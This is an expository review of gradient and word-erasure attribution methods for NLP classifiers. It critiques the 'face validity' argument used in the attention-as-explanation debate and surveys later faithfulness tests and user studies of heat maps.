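# Input-gradient and word-erasure explanations in NLP: the face validity argument and its limits

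## What the two methods compute and why they were called face valid

Input-gradient and word-erasure methods score how much each word of a text mattered to the output of a neural network. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, use them to find out, for example, which words of a film review led a program to label it negative. An input-gradient method uses calculus to measure how fast the output changes as the numbers that represent a word change. A word-erasure method removes the word, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Both produce an attribution, a list with one score per word, which software usually displays as a heat map over the text.

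In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights, a set of numbers inside many language models, explain those models' outputs. They compared the weights with gradient and erasure scores and found that the two often disagree. Their conclusion depends on those scores being sound, and to support this they appealed to the scores' "face validity", a term from psychological testing for a measure that looks as if it measures what it should. It is hard to say how anyone could check the scores, because nobody has an independent record of which words an ordinary network used.

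### From words to probabilities

A text classifier assigns a text to one of several classes, such as positive and negative. It starts by splitting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. One can write the token at position $t$ as a one-hot vector $x_t$, which has $|V|$ entries, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix $E$, which has one row for each vocabulary item, selects the token's row. This row is the token's embedding $e_t$, a vector of 300 numbers in most of Jain and Wallace's models.

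The rest of the network turns the embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ into one raw score per class, the logit, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities. Below, $f_c$ is the output for class $c$, which may be the logit or the probability. Gradient methods depend on embeddings being continuous, unlike tokens, which are discrete. There is no word halfway between "dull" and "bright", but the network can compute an output for the point halfway between their embeddings.

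### Gradient scores

The input gradient $\nabla_{e_t} f_c$ is the vector of rates at which the output changes as each number in the embedding of token $t$ changes. An attribution needs one number per token, and one way to get it is to take the vector's length, the gradient norm:

$$\lVert \nabla_{e_t} f_c \rVert_2$$

This is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a very small distance in any direction. Another way is to take the dot product with the embedding, which gives gradient×input:

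$$\nabla_{e_t} f_c \cdot e_t$$

Gradient×input has a sign, so it separates words that push the output up from words that push it down. It is also a linear estimate of how far the output would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero. Both scores take one forward pass (running the network from input to output) and one backward pass (applying the chain rule from output back to input), however long the text is.

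Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input would change the output. Gradient×input measures saliency, which is the effect of the word that is there. A model can be sensitive to changes at a position even when the current word contributed nothing to the output.

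A gradient describes the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and a well-fitted classifier's output may be nearly flat there, so that all the gradients come out close to zero. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, get around this saturation by averaging gradients along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline input $b$, such as all-zero vectors or a row of mask tokens (placeholders for a missing word), and ends at the real input. With $m$ steps the score of token $t$ is

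$$(e_t - b_t)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_t} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - b)\right)$$

and the cost is $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes. The user has to choose the baseline, and the scores depend on the choice.

### The leave-one-out score

Word erasure needs no calculus. If $x_{-t}$ is the text without token $t$, the leave-one-out score is

$$f_c(x) - f_c(x_{-t})$$

Word erasure takes $n+1$ forward passes for a text of $n$ tokens, one for the whole text and one for each removal. The film reviews in Jain and Wallace's data average 179 tokens, so they need about 180 passes each. The hospital discharge summaries in the same data average around 2,000 tokens, which makes the method slow.

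"Without token $t$" can mean several things. Deleting the token makes the text one token shorter and shifts every later token one position earlier. Replacing its embedding with a zero vector keeps the length, but the zero vector is normally not the embedding of any word. A mask token also keeps the length. Some language models are trained with mask tokens throughout, but for others a mask token is as unusual an input as the zero vector. Substituting another word keeps the input looking like text, but the score then compares two words and depends on the substitute. Bastings and Filippova warn that the output may change because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because an important word is missing.

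A toy classifier shows how much these choices matter. Suppose it averages the embeddings of the words in "a dull film" and takes the dot product of that average with the weights (1, −1) to get the logit for "positive". The logit is −0.4, which gives a probability of about 0.40.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient norm | Gradient×input | Leave-one-out, zero vector | Leave-one-out, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
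| a | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| dull | (0.5, 2.0) | 0.47 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.55 |
| film | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The gradient norm cannot distinguish the words here, because the same weights act on every position. Gradient×input and zero-vector removal agree exactly, as they must in a linear model, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline would match them. These methods give "film" a score of 0 because its embedding adds nothing to the sum, whereas deletion gives it 0.2. Both scores are correct. Deleting "film" makes the classifier average over two words instead of three, which gives "dull" more weight, so the presence of "film" did make the output less negative.

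### The versions in the 2019 comparison

Jain and Wallace define their gradient score differently on paper. They take the derivative of the output with respect to the one-hot entry of the word that is present, and then its absolute value. A short calculation shows that this is gradient×input without its sign. The embedding is a sum over the vocabulary, $e_t = \sum_w x_{tw} E_w$, where $E_w$ is the row for word $w$. By the chain rule,

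$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{tw}} = \nabla_{e_t} f_c \cdot \frac{\partial e_t}{\partial x_{tw}} = \nabla_{e_t} f_c \cdot E_w$$

When $w$ is the word at position $t$, the row $E_w$ is $e_t$ itself, and the right-hand side becomes $\nabla_{e_t} f_c \cdot e_t$.

Dropping the gradient's sign gives a word that pushes towards "positive" the same score as one that pushes equally hard towards "negative". The leave-one-out score is also unsigned. It is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) between the output probabilities before and after a word is removed. With only two classes, differentiating the logit or the probability gives the same ranking of words by gradient, because converting between them multiplies every token's gradient in a text by the same factor. The comparison with attention used only ranks.

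### Why attention was in dispute

Most of these models were recurrent networks, which read the tokens in order (here in both directions) and produce an internal vector, the hidden state $h_t$, at each position. An attention layer assigns each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. The weights give one number per token without extra computation, and researchers commonly displayed them as heat maps and treated the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the output. Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of this practice. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. In one negative review, the attention heat map highlighted "waste". They constructed weights that highlighted "was" instead,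 and the output stayed at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to this second test because Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, one text at a time, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the given one false. They then trained whole models to copy the original predictions with different attention, and succeeded, though with less extreme weights than the hand-set ones. They also froze attention at uniform weights and found that this hardly reduced performance on some datasets. On a news-classification task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can hardly explain much where the model does as well without it. Opinion of attention as an explanation has not recovered since. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of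 Evaluation* (2026) rates attention as failing all three of its standards (falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability), though none of the four families of methods it rates meets all three.

Both sides accepted gradient and leave-one-out measures as the standard for comparison. Wiegreffe and Pinter called these measures "well-grounded", found the correlation experiment convincing and turned to other questions.

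### The face validity sentence

Jain and Wallace reported that attention correlates only weakly with the two importance measures in recurrent models. They wrote that this should trouble anyone who treats attention as explanatory, "given the face validity of input gradient/erasure based explanations". They cited Ross and colleagues (2017), who trained models with a penalty on their input gradients, and Li and colleagues (2016), who erased words and parts of word representations.

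When two measures disagree, at least one of them fails to measure the thing in question, but the disagreement alone does not show which. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, distinguishes two relevant kinds of evidence. A measure has face validity if its results look plausible, and convergent validity if they correlate with other measures of the same thing. Jain and Wallace tested attention for convergent validity against the gradient and erasure methods. When the correlation was weak, they blamed attention because they considered the other two methods face valid.

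They explain the appeal further elsewhere in the paper, writing that gradient and leave-one-out scores have "known semantics". For example, a leave-one-out score of 0.2 means that removing the word shifts the probability by 0.2. An attention weight of 0.2 has no comparable interpretation in terms of the words, because the hidden state it multiplies may already contain information from the whole sentence. By this argument, if another method disagrees with gradient and leave-one-out scores, we should suspect the other method because the meaning of these scores is clear.

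Jain and Wallace say that they do not mean the alternative measures to count as "ground truth", that the measures are not sufficient by themselves to interpret a neural model, and that people can find them hard to interpret in nonlinear networks. They also admit that how strong the correlation ought to be is subjective. These concessions weaken the argument, because if the measures may themselves be wrong about importance, weak agreement with them counts against attention only as far as one already trusts them. Jain and Wallace respond by appealing again to convergence, noting that attention disagreed with more than one such measure while the measures mostly agreed with each other.

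Bastings and Filippova argue more directly for preferring these methods. They say that people who use attention as explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that these people are usually model developers, who need an accurate account more than a persuasive one. Gradient and erasure methods typically take into account the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the output. Attention weights belong to a single point in that computation, after the recurrent network has mixed the words together. Bastings and Filippova ask why researchers who judge attention by comparing it with gradients don't use the gradients instead. The effort of computing gradients is a poor reason not to, since a backward pass takes little computation and one line of code.

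This is a strong reason to drop attention for that purpose, but a weaker reason to believe any particular replacement. The four scores defined above all depend on the whole network, yet they differ even on a three-word text, so covering the whole computation cannot be enough to make a score right. Bastings and Filippova do not endorse a specific method, and they grant that a flat list of word scores is an explanation only in a very narrow sense.

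The defence does not fully apply to Jain and Wallace's own gradient, because they blocked it from flowing through the attention layer. Their score measures the effect of a small change to a word with the attention weights held fixed. A word can also affect the output by changing how much attention other words get, and their gradient omits this effect. They deliberately did this to match what a reader of an attention heat map sees. Their leave-one-out scores include the effect, and they report comparable results with those scores.

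### Face validity in psychometrics

The term "face validity" comes from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, where it has a poor reputation. According to the textbook chapter *Validity*, a depression questionnaire, for example, has face validity if a typical non-expert who looks at the items will believe that they belong in a measure of depression. In 1947, Mosier called the idea dangerous because it is "glib and comforting" to people who lack the time, resources or competence to demonstrate validity in any other way (quoted in Newfields, 2002, *Challenging the notion of face validity*). Karelitz (2013), in *Using Public Opinion to Inform the Validation of Test Scores*, thinks that later readers partly misunderstood Mosier, whose complaint was about vagueness. Mosier advised anyone tempted by the term to describe fully what they meant by it. The term has all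 but disappeared from the technical literature, and the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a major reference work in the field, omits it.

Nevo's *Face Validity Revisited* (1985) tried to make face validity respectable by making it measurable. It defines face validity as a rating of how suitable a test is for its intended use, given by people who take the test, non-professionals who use its results, or members of the public. According to Karelitz, Nevo cared about these ratings because they affect how hard candidates prepare, whether people agree to sit the test, and what decision makers, the media and the courts think of it. These reasons all concern whether people accept a test, and a test that people accept can still give wrong scores. Psychometricians therefore rank face validity as weak evidence, since it rests on subjective impressions, often those of people who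 do not know the relevant science.

Face validity provides some evidence that a measure is sound, but only weak evidence. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe it as a "sniff test" and a prerequisite for anything stronger. A measure is unlikely to be sound if its results look absurd, but sensible-looking results don't establish that it is. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already made a similar point about research on explaining models. They wrote that the field relied on a feeling of "you'll know it when you see it", which passes a first test of face validity with human subjects but leaves many questions unanswerable.

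One argument from the measurement literature supports Jain and Wallace. In *The Concept of Face Validity* (1979), Turner held that the usual contrast between face validity and deeper kinds is misleading. As Karelitz reports the argument, some tests must be valid on their face for other tests to be valid at all, or the analysis is logically flawed. If a measure can be validated only by comparing it with another measure, the chain of comparisons has to begin with a measure accepted without one. Gradient and erasure scores may be a reasonable place to begin. But the case for them rests on an expert's understanding of a formula, and psychometricians would use the term "content validity" for an expert's judgement that a measure matches its concept. By "face validity", Jain and Wallace could mean that the heat maps look right to readers or that the formulas look like good definitions of importance,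 though their mention of known semantics suggests they mean the formulas.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and three claims

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have one without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the plausible explanation shown with it gives the model's real grounds. If the explanation is unfaithful, it does more harm by being convincing.

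Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. In another example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of explanations should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. If they are right, sensible-looking heat maps are not evidence that gradient or erasure scores are faithful.

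The formulas remain, and what they establish depends on which of three claims someone attaches to a score:

- (a) The score is the correct value of its own formula.
- (b) The score predicts what a stated change to the input would do to the output.
- (c) The score shows which words the model relied on.

Claim (a) holds whenever the software has no bugs. It also holds for attention weights, since a weight of 0.2 is exactly the weight that the layer applied, so correctness in this sense is no reason to prefer gradients to attention. Claim (b) is guaranteed only for certain changes to the input. A leave-one-out score meets it for removing one word in one particular way, because the score is the measured result of that removal. A gradient meets it for vanishingly small movements of an embedding. For any other change, such as deleting five words together, both scores are predictions, which an experimenter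 can test.

Claim (c) is what people usually want from an explanation, and it does not follow from the others. Suppose a classifier outputs "negative" whenever a review contains "dull" or "tedious", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone does not change the output, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero. These scores are correct and predict the effect of each single deletion, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model relied on neither word. "Known semantics" guarantees (a) and the automatic cases of (b), but the verdict against attention as an explanation is about (c).

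### What a test of faithfulness has to assume

Nobody can observe reliance directly, so every test of (c) depends on an assumption about what faithful explanations would be like. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three such assumptions, mostly unstated, behind the tests researchers had been using. They listed these assumptions without claiming that they were true.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Wiegreffe and Pinter used adversarially trained models for a test of this kind. The assumption is doubtful, since two programs can compute the same answers by different procedures. It also affects the two families of methods differently. If two models give identical outputs on every text,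 including shortened ones, their deletion scores must also be identical. Their gradients may still differ, because gradients depend on the network's behaviour at embedding values that no text produces.

According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method then fails if its explanations change a lot between two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs. Researchers have tested this on images by shifting every input by a constant or adding small perturbations. Text is harder to test, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, because it is discrete and the smallest possible edit is a whole token, which may change the meaning.

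Heat maps rely on the *linearity assumption*, which holds that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others and that each part contributes independently. If so, deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest should change the decision, and deleting the lowest-ranked words should not. Researchers turned these expectations into two measures, comprehensiveness (how much the output changes when the top-ranked words are deleted) and sufficiency (how well those words alone preserve the output). The classifier that needed only "dull" or "tedious" violates the assumption, because each word's contribution depends on whether the other is present.

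All three lend themselves to disproof, because a single pair of models or inputs can refute the claim that a method is always faithful, while confirming it would require checking an enormous number of cases. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to eventually fail such tests, since an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and by definition loses information. They therefore proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of asking whether a method is faithful or not. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or trustworthy in one region of the input space but not in another. They left the definition of such a scale as an open challenge to the field.

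## Inspection by readers: the 2016 word-erasure study and later user tests

Jain and Wallace (2019) relied on Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) for the face validity of erasure. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky proposed one procedure for studying many parts of a neural network. They removed a part, ran the network again and measured how much worse or better it did on the correct answer. They applied this to single numbers in a word's embedding, hidden units (the numbers a network computes between its input and output), words and groups of words. To show that the word scores are sound, they relied almost entirely on lists and heat maps for readers to inspect.

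### The importance formula

Li and colleagues measure performance by the loss, $L_e = -\log P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $c$ of example $e$. The loss is zero when the network is certain of the right answer, and it grows as that probability falls. To erase dimension $d$ of an embedding they set it to zero, which changes the loss to $L_{e \setminus d}$. The importance of the dimension is the average relative change over a set $E$ of examples:

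$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\frac{L_e - L_{e \setminus d}}{L_e}$$

They use the same formula for words, without specifying whether they deleted an erased word or set its embedding to zero.

The printed formula has the wrong sign for the results in the paper. Erasing a useful word raises the loss, which makes the numerator negative, so useful words should get negative scores. In the tables they get positive ones. Treating $L_e$ as the log-probability itself would not help, because the sign cancels in the division. The tables fit the opposite subtraction, which for one example and one word $w$ is

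$$\frac{L_{e \setminus w}}{L_e} - 1$$

This quantity has no upper limit, but it cannot fall below −1 because a loss is never negative. The published word scores range from −0.93 to 104. Li and colleagues at one point describe these scores as averaged differences in log-likelihood, with no division, but a difference of 104 would mean that erasing the word made the correct label about $10^{45}$ times less probable.

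The sign error is easy to correct, but the division causes more trouble. When a network is confident and correct, its loss is close to zero, so dividing by the loss gives a very large score.

| Probability of the correct label before erasure | After erasure | Fall in probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.099 | 104 |
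| 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.49 | −0.99 |

A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 leaves the decision unchanged, yet it scores about seven times as much as a fall from 0.6 to 0.3. Equal and opposite changes in probability also get scores of very different sizes. Removing a word scores 68 if it lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.5, but −0.99 if it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.99.

Li and colleagues' score also always measures a word's effect on the correct label, whereas the leave-one-out score that Jain and Wallace used compares the network's outputs before and after a removal, without reference to the correct label. When the network is wrong, the words that drove it to its answer therefore tend to get negative scores under Li and colleagues' method.

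### Redundant dimensions

Li and colleagues first applied the formula to two widely used sets of 50-dimensional embeddings, word2vec and GloVe. They trained small networks on eight tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, recognising names and predicting word frequency, then set one dimension at a time to zero. Several word2vec dimensions stood out, and related tasks shared some of them. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task.

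They removed dimension 31 and retrained the networks, and dimension 26 became dominant instead. Importance spread over many dimensions only when they removed both. The retrained networks did about as well as the originals. Part-of-speech accuracy was 0.912 with all dimensions, 0.915 without dimension 31 and 0.914 without either. Across the seven classification tasks, removing both dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.006. On one of these tasks, classifying single words by sentiment, accuracy fell from 0.857 to 0.818 with only dimension 31 removed, but was 0.860 with both removed. The test set for that task has only 446 words, so the drop is probably noise.

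The squared error for predicting word frequency did rise, from 0.349 to 0.413. This makes sense because word frequency accounts for 55% of the variation in the size of dimension 31 and 27% for dimension 26. The link between these dimensions and word frequency is the best-supported finding in the paper, since the correlation and the retraining both support it and neither depends on whether a heat map looks reasonable.

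The high score of dimension 31 was correct for the first network, which did worse without it. But the tasks did not require dimension 31, since a network trained without it did equally well. Dimension 26 also held useful information, although the first network relied on it much less. An erasure score describes one trained network, and which of several redundant sources that network uses depends on its training.

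The experiment shows that ordinary embeddings contain redundant sources of information. It does not show that a single network used two such sources at once, which is when erasing either one has no effect and both score zero. Film reviews are redundant too, since a critic who dislikes a film usually says so more than once.

Importance was concentrated in a few dimensions at the input but spread more evenly across hidden units in higher layers, where zeroing any one unit had little effect. Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units so that a network cannot depend on a few of them, also spread importance more evenly. In both cases, the units can be essential together even if each one has a low score.

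### Word scores in three sentiment models

To score words, Li and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews, labelled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They trained a simple recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory) and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. Their accuracies on whole sentences were 0.453, 0.501 and 0.526, respectively. Li and colleagues averaged each word's score over the test examples that contain it.

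| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Simple recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| dreadful | 44 | 32 | 6.2 |
| pathetic | 17 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| wonderful | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bidirectional LSTM is the most sensitive of the three to deleting sentiment words and the simple network the least, presumably because gates help a network focus on such words. But the formula could produce this pattern even if the models focused on those words equally. If erasing a word lowers the probability by 0.3, the score is about 36 in a model that starts at 0.99 and 1.4 in one that starts at 0.6. More accurate models are often more confident, and Li and colleagues report the accuracies but not the confidence, so their comparison cannot separate sensitivity from confidence.

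Rankings within one model have the same problem. A word ranks higher if it tends to occur in sentences that the model classifies with high confidence, as "masterpiece" probably does. Averaging makes this worse, because a single sentence in which the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.9 has a score of over 1,000. The average score of 104 for "masterpiece" may be due to a handful of such sentences.

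Li and colleagues support the word scores by showing that they look right. Sentiment words score highest, neutral words score low, and the heat maps highlight words such as "loved" and "greatest". This is evidence that the scores are plausible. It has some value, because a network that grades sentiment with some success has to use sentiment words somehow, and a method that never ranked them highly would be suspect. But a program that ignored the network and looked up each word in a dictionary of sentiment terms would produce lists that look just as good.

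### Negative scores as error analysis

A word has a negative score if removing it improved the prediction, and Li and colleagues use these words to find out why models fail. In the bidirectional LSTM, the most negative score is −0.90, for "revelatory" in the negatively labeled example "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Erasing the word cut the loss to a tenth of its former value.

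They identify four patterns in such cases. A sentiment word may describe the film's content rather than its quality, as "shame" does in a sentence about a film that evokes shame. The context may reverse the word's usual meaning ("the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer"). The word may appear in an unreal or ironic statement ("i should be enjoying this"), or in a clause that the rest of the sentence outweighs, as with "revelatory". These are sensible hypotheses about what confuses a sentiment model.

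Other entries in the same lists fit none of the four. "Captivating" scores −0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", which is labelled positive. Perhaps the word pushed the model towards "very positive", one grade too high. "Comedy" scores −0.70 in "a pleasant romantic comedy", for no obvious reason. These scores may reflect how the network works, or they may be by-products of the method. Readers cannot tell which from the list, even if its other entries make sense.

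### The fewest words that change a decision

Scoring one word at a time cannot show what a phrase contributes, so Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's label. A review of 120 words has about $10^{36}$ possible sets, too many to try, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. A second network goes through the review and selects which words to remove. If removing the set $D$ changes the label, the reward is $1/|D|$, which is larger for smaller sets. Otherwise the reward is zero. A penalty for switching between keeping and removing words within a sentence favours unbroken phrases. The model under study does not change while the second network is trained.

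Erasing several words together can find redundant words that single erasures miss. If a classifier needs only one of "dull" and "tedious", removing both reveals their effect.

Li and colleagues applied the search to TripAdvisor hotel reviews, in which guests also rate aspects such as rooms, service, value and location from 1 to 5. They compared a bidirectional LSTM with a memory network, a model that applies attention to words and sentences. They presented the results as marked passages in four reviews. For the memory network, the search mostly removed phrases about the aspect being rated. For the LSTM, it removed more words, and sometimes passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues inferred from this that the memory network is the better model. It was indeed more accurate, at 39.4% for room ratings against the LSTM's 29.8%.

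The inference may well be correct, but it allows no result to count against the search. Li and colleagues credit the method when it removes sensible phrases and blame the model when it doesn't. A search that failed to find the smallest set would also remove too many words, including some from irrelevant passages, and the marked reviews would look the same. The penalty for broken-up selections adds to the problem by making the output resemble what a person would underline, whatever the model responds to.

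### The paper's criticism of gradients

Jain and Wallace claimed face validity for both gradients and erasure, but Li and colleagues treat the two differently. They criticize an earlier paper, which Li and Jurafsky co-authored, for measuring the importance of inputs with first derivatives, which they say relies on the "overly strong assumption" that the decision score is a linear combination of the input features.

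The criticism applies to readers who treat the gradient as a whole word's contribution, because they extend a local rate of change over a large distance. It is too strong for readers who treat the gradient only as a local rate, which exists whether or not the network is linear. Either way, a paper that introduces erasure partly to remedy the shortcomings of gradients is poor support for the face validity of gradients.

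### Comparing attributions with human-marked words

Researchers can make inspection more systematic by asking people in advance which words matter and then counting how many of them a method selects. This gives a number that other researchers can reproduce, rather than a vague impression. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, collected such annotations from users for texts and images.

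The number is hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) points out that a mismatch may mean that the explanation method is poor, that the model is inaccurate, or that the model reasons differently from people. Developers often want explanations in order to discover the last two. High agreement is also ambiguous, because the sentiment dictionary would achieve it too.

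Human highlights are informative about human decisions. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) used film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that supported their verdict, and trained a language model to predict the verdicts. With 600 reviews, the model's accuracy was 75.5%, rising to 81.5% when they also trained it to focus on the highlighted passages. The people who highlighted these passages had some knowledge of why they judged the films as they did, but they have no such knowledge of a neural network's decisions.

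### How people read a heat map

Inspection also assumes that readers correctly read the importance scores that a heat map displays. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this with 50 crowdworkers, who each saw 150 sentences from online reviews with the words shaded in red. They rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been "to the model". The researchers randomised the shades to separate the effect of the colour from that of the text.

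Colour had the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But the workers also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and to words with strongly positive or negative meanings. One participant saw a full stop shaded red, could not see why it would matter and rated it 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Schuff and colleagues think that people partly answer the easier question of which words they themselves would find important.

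The effect of word length recurred in a German study with 25 participants and in a third study with 60, which used integrated gradients from a real sentiment model. The effect of a word's sentiment did not recur in the third study. Showing the scores as bar charts instead of shading removed the effect of word length. Schuff and colleagues stress that these findings are separate from faithfulness, because people can misread a perfectly faithful score. The findings still weaken inspection as evidence. If readers' own opinions affect how they read a heat map, they will tend to find it more reasonable than the scores warrant.

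### Guessing the model's output from highlighted words

Other researchers asked readers to predict the model's output, a task with a right answer. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, trained one neural network to classify film reviews as positive or negative and another to assign newsgroup posts to Christianity or atheism. Crowdworkers saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed the network's output. Nguyen told them the network could be wrong and deliberately included many texts it had misclassified. Nguyen collected 8,100 judgements from 445 workers on the reviews and 7,200 from 406 workers on the posts.

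Nguyen chose the highlighted words by word omission, by the signed gradient, at random, or with LIME. LIME removes random groups of words from a text many times, then fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

| Highlighting method | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Word omission | 86.8% | 74.4% |
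| Gradient | 85.1% | 79.0% |

The misclassified texts are the most informative, because a worker who simply judges the review will guess the network's output wrong. On positive reviews that the network had classified as negative, workers were right 35.5% of the time with ten random words highlighted, 78.1% with ten words chosen by omission, and 72.9% with ten chosen by the gradient. Nguyen also replaced some of the gradient's top ten words with random ones. On reviews that the network had correctly classified as positive, workers' accuracy fell steadily from 94.0% with no replacements to 73.6% with eight. These results show that the words these methods select help readers predict the output.

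Highlights may help readers guess a network's prediction without showing how the network reached it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that Nguyen's workers saw the explanation of the prediction they had to guess, so the explanation could reveal the answer. A reader who sees "funniest" and "hilarious" highlighted will guess "positive", whether or not the network used those words. Pruthi and colleagues describe an extreme case, a method that highlights the first word of the text for one class and the second word for the other. Anyone who knows this code can predict every output but learns nothing from the highlights about the model's reasons.

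Faithful highlights can also fail this test. For one negative review that the network had classified as positive, word omission selected "quentin", "clint", "hair" and "unhappy", among others, and most workers guessed wrong. According to Nguyen, the network had learned from its training data to associate words like "quentin" and "clint" with praise. If so, the highlights were accurate and a developer would have wanted to see them, but they misled readers because the associations were strange.

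### Predicting outputs on new texts

Hase and Bansal tested participants on different texts from the ones explained, to keep explanations from leaking the answer. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. In the main version of the test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then repeated the task after seeing the same 16 examples with explanations added, so any improvement should come from the explanations. In a second version, they predicted how the model would respond to an altered copy of a text, with an explanation only for the original. Hase and Bansal balanced right and wrong model predictions so that knowing the true label did not help.

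Participants gave 2,166 responses in 39 user tests, which used film-review sentences and a table of personal data for predicting income. On text, they predicted the model's output correctly 62.7% of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, and the best of the five methods raised it by 3.8. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the margins of error were about nine to thirteen points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. LIME helped on the income data, where it raised accuracy by 11.3 points.

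The study provides only indirect evidence about gradient and erasure scores. Hase and Bansal did not test gradients, and they used erasure in only one method. That method explains a prediction by the input's similarity to a stored example, and it zeroes embeddings to find which words contribute to that similarity.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings are close to face validity in the psychometric sense. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted whether a participant later answered correctly. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This result does not rule out a relationship, but it does not support evaluating explanations by asking people whether they seem good.

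Pruthi and colleagues obtained a similar result with 30 crowdworkers, who saw 40 film reviews with explanations and then predicted a model's output on 20 reviews without explanations. Workers who had seen LIME's highlights were right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for attention weights and 75% for random highlights. With ten people in each group, the differences were not significant. People may be unable to learn a complicated model from a few dozen examples, however good the explanations are.

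### Neural networks in place of readers

Pruthi and colleagues therefore replaced the human learners with neural networks, which can train on thousands of examples. A "teacher" model classified film reviews with 93.5% accuracy, and "student" models learned to imitate its outputs. During training, the students also received the 10% of words that an attribution method ranked highest in each review, but at test time they received only the text. One student was BERT, a pretrained language model, which learned to direct its attention to the highlighted words. The other was a bidirectional LSTM without attention, which learned to predict the highlighted words as a second task. The table gives the percentage of new reviews on which each student's classification matched the teacher's.

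| Highlights in training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 71.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 75.8 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 77.3 |
| Gradient×input | 91.7 | 77.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 78.1 |

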